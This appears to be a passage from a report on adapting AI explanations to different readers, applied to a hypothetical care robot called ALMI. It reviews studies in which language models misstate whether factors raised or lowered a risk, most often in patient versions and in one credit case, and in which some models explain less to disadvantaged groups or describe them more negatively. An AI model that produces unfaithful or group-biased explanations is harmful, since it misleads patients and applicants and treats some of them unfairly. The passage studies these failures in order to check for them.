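An explanation rewritten for a particular kind of reader may not suit that reader. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) asked people to guess the intended reader of 72 explanations of automated plans. They were right 49.8% of the time for a construction task and 62.4% for an agricultural one. In the construction task, they recognised texts for domain experts most often (55.0%) and texts for non-experts least often (36.7%). Telling a model to "write for a layperson" may therefore produce a text that a layperson wouldn't recognise as meant for her.

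### Whether the new words stay true

To be faithful, a rewritten explanation must match the technical explanation, which must itself match what the system did. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) defines faithfulness as matching the technical explanation and assumes that the technical explanation is accurate. A program can test whether the two explanations match by extracting each claim from the rewritten text and comparing it with the original.

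In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) used such a check on XstrAI, which explains predictions of diabetes and stroke to clinicians, patients and data scientists. XstrAI stores the prediction and its Shapley values on a fixed card, much as ALMI's views share one record. One language model plans the explanation, another writes it, and a third reviews it and can request up to two revisions. They compared XstrAI with a single model that received only the card and an instruction about the reader. The table shows how often the texts kept each factor's direction, meaning whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. A language model extracted the directions from the texts.

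| Reader | Single instruction (Qwen model) | XstrAI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Data scientist | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Patient | 0.99 | 0.70 |

The patients' version lost much more than the others, and patients are the least able to notice. Some of the mismatches may come from text that left a factor's direction vague. But in one patient text, the reviewing model found high blood pressure listed as a reason for a positive prediction when it had counted against it. Three other language models, acting as judges, still ranked XstrAI's patient texts above those from the single instruction, so their preference is a poor substitute for checking faithfulness.

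XstrAI also moved factors that patients can change, such as weight, up by an average of 0.62 places. This is useful as advice, but a patient may wrongly conclude that her weight mattered more than her age. The patient texts also required about twelve years of schooling to read, which would make them too difficult for many of ALMI's users.

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) found a worse error in a credit-scoring system. They gave a language model strict instructions and the four main factors behind a decision, including whether each had raised or lowered the risk. In the case they audited, the model said three of the four had raised the risk when they had lowered it. The model was very small, with 2.7 billion parameters, and this was only one case. But they rightly conclude that a team has to check the model's text, because careful instructions don't guarantee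 a correct result.

Errors can also affect some groups more than others. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models explain unfavourable predictions about credit, education and work. They gave the models each person's true sex, age or other protected characteristic, withheld it, or swapped it for another. When given the characteristic, the models explained less to some disadvantaged groups or described them more negatively. False statements instead came from particular values in the data, such as a type of account, that were more common in some groups. Withholding the characteristic mostly removed the differences in tone and coverage, but only a more faithful model removed the differences in accuracy.

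ALMI's team would need to check more than numbers. "She refused help at 10:00:00, so the robot called at 10:02:00" gives the correct times but the wrong reason. The program should compare who did what, in which order and for what reason. For a robot with 39 rules, it is probably easier to use approved sentences, as for the "why" button, and let a program fill in the times.

### Fixed views and adjustable views

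Hoffman and colleagues describe an IBM demonstration with separate interfaces for a bank customer, a loan officer and a data scientist. A team can test fixed views like these thoroughly before release, and two lawyers reading about the same call will see the same text. But a fixed view may not suit someone with several roles, and most of the professionals Hoffman and colleagues interviewed had held more than one. Some also had to explain the system to someone else. A lawyer for ALMI's user, for instance, needs one version for the court and another for her client.

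Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues (2026), in *PONTE*, let readers adjust the text. Their system describes a reader's preferences with four numbers between 0 and 1, for technical language, length, depth of analysis and practical advice. It starts with typical values for a role, such as patient or clinician. After each explanation, the reader comments in her own words, and a language model turns the comment into a requested change between −1 and 1 for each number:

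```
new setting = old setting + 0.2 × requested change
```

Suppose a nurse starts at 0.3 for technical language and asks for all the details. If the model scores this request as 1, her setting rises to 0.5, and a second such request raises it to 0.7. The system then checks that the numbers in the new text match the original explanation. Vineis and colleagues didn't ask people to judge correctness, because they consider that these checks guarantee it. But checking the numbers wouldn't catch the wrong reason in the sentence about ALMI's call.

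They also cite a warning against personalising explanations to minute details about the user instead of to broader roles and the needs of the domain. The findings of Van den Bulck and colleagues support this warning, since a model may use personal details to explain less to some people. ALMI should adapt to what a reader asks for and shouldn't use her age or background to infer what she can understand.

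It seems best to start each role with a fixed view and let the reader change its length, vocabulary and format. She shouldn't be able to remove the core facts, which for this call are the refusal, the alarm, the rule and the times. The system should also store the version she saw, because a later dispute may depend on what she knew.

### Testing what readers can do

Most of the studies above asked people what they thought of an explanation. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), a study with ten novices and ten experts, also set out to measure usability and satisfaction. These ratings can show that a screen is confusing, but they miss more serious problems. In the loan experiment, people rated the explanations about equally clear, complete and useful with every explanation interface, but those who talked to GPT-4 kept their own correct answers much less often than those who used the dashboard.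 In *ProfileXAI* (2025), Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues report that explanations based on Shapley values received the highest satisfaction ratings, while LIME had the best balance of fidelity and robustness.

A more informative test is whether readers can predict what the system will do, find a fault, or contest a result. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) examines prediction through "counterfactual simulatability", which is whether someone who has read a model's explanation can predict its answer to a changed version of the question. The study's 28 volunteers were all students, so a similar test for ALMI would need lawyers, carers and users as well.

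ALMI's team could use these tasks:

| Reader | Task after reading the view | Successful result |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicist | Predict what the robot does if a user says the smoke is only from burnt toast | She expects a call, because the smoke rule has no exceptions |
| Developer | Find out why the robot called after the second fall | She finds that the software treated an unclear answer as agreement |
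| Lawyer | Decide whether the record of the second fall supports a complaint | She notices the "no" in the transcript |
| Operator | Decide within thirty seconds whether to stop a call | She stops a wrong call and allows a right one |
| User or carer | Read a notice that wrongly states that the user refused help | She identifies the wrong entry and reports it |

Each task needs a comparison group that gets the same facts without the view. If half the cases end in a call, someone who guesses whether the robot will call is right half the time on average. The test should also include cases where common sense gives the wrong prediction, since otherwise readers could succeed without using the explanation. For the tasks about faults and complaints, some records must be correct, so that a person who objects to everything doesn't get a perfect score.

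The team should report results separately for people with different expertise, because an average could hide the fact that a view works well for lawyers who program and badly for all other lawyers.

### What the design guides get right

In *Guideline for user interface design of explainable AI* (2025), Leijnen, Maathuis and colleagues call a system sufficiently explainable if it meets the requirements of the AI Act and the GDPR and people can use it properly. The second condition is valuable because, as Górski objects, an explanation can comply formally and still be unusable. The guideline works through a problem from the financial sector and offers interface designs that teams can adapt to other fields. ALMI's team could borrow a layout but would have to test it again, because an operator with thirty seconds is in a very different situation from a loan officer at a desk.

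The telecommunications company Orange describes a four-step method for producing explanations: study who needs them and for what activity, specify them, design them together with the interface, and evaluate a prototype with users. It recommends involving the intended readers at every step. It also suggests that a customer service agent may need only two or three key factors, which fits the finding that experts want short texts. For ALMI's operator, the refusal has to be one of those factors.

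Orange's evaluation criteria include whether explanations help people achieve their goals, which could be measured with tests of prediction, fault-finding and contesting. However, its only example of a specific test is a questionnaire. The criteria also include how explanations affect trust, but more trust is a good result only if the system deserves it. CSIRO's pattern is weaker on this point because it lists increased trust as a benefit of explanations and includes a recommendation to make interfaces more human-like to increase it. Given the results of the GPT-4 experiment, this looks risky for a robot that people need to overrule when it is wrong.

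Orange warns that laboratory tests aren't enough and recommends studying real use over long periods. For ALMI, this would mean checking after several months whether operators still stop wrong calls and whether users and carers still report mistakes in their notices.
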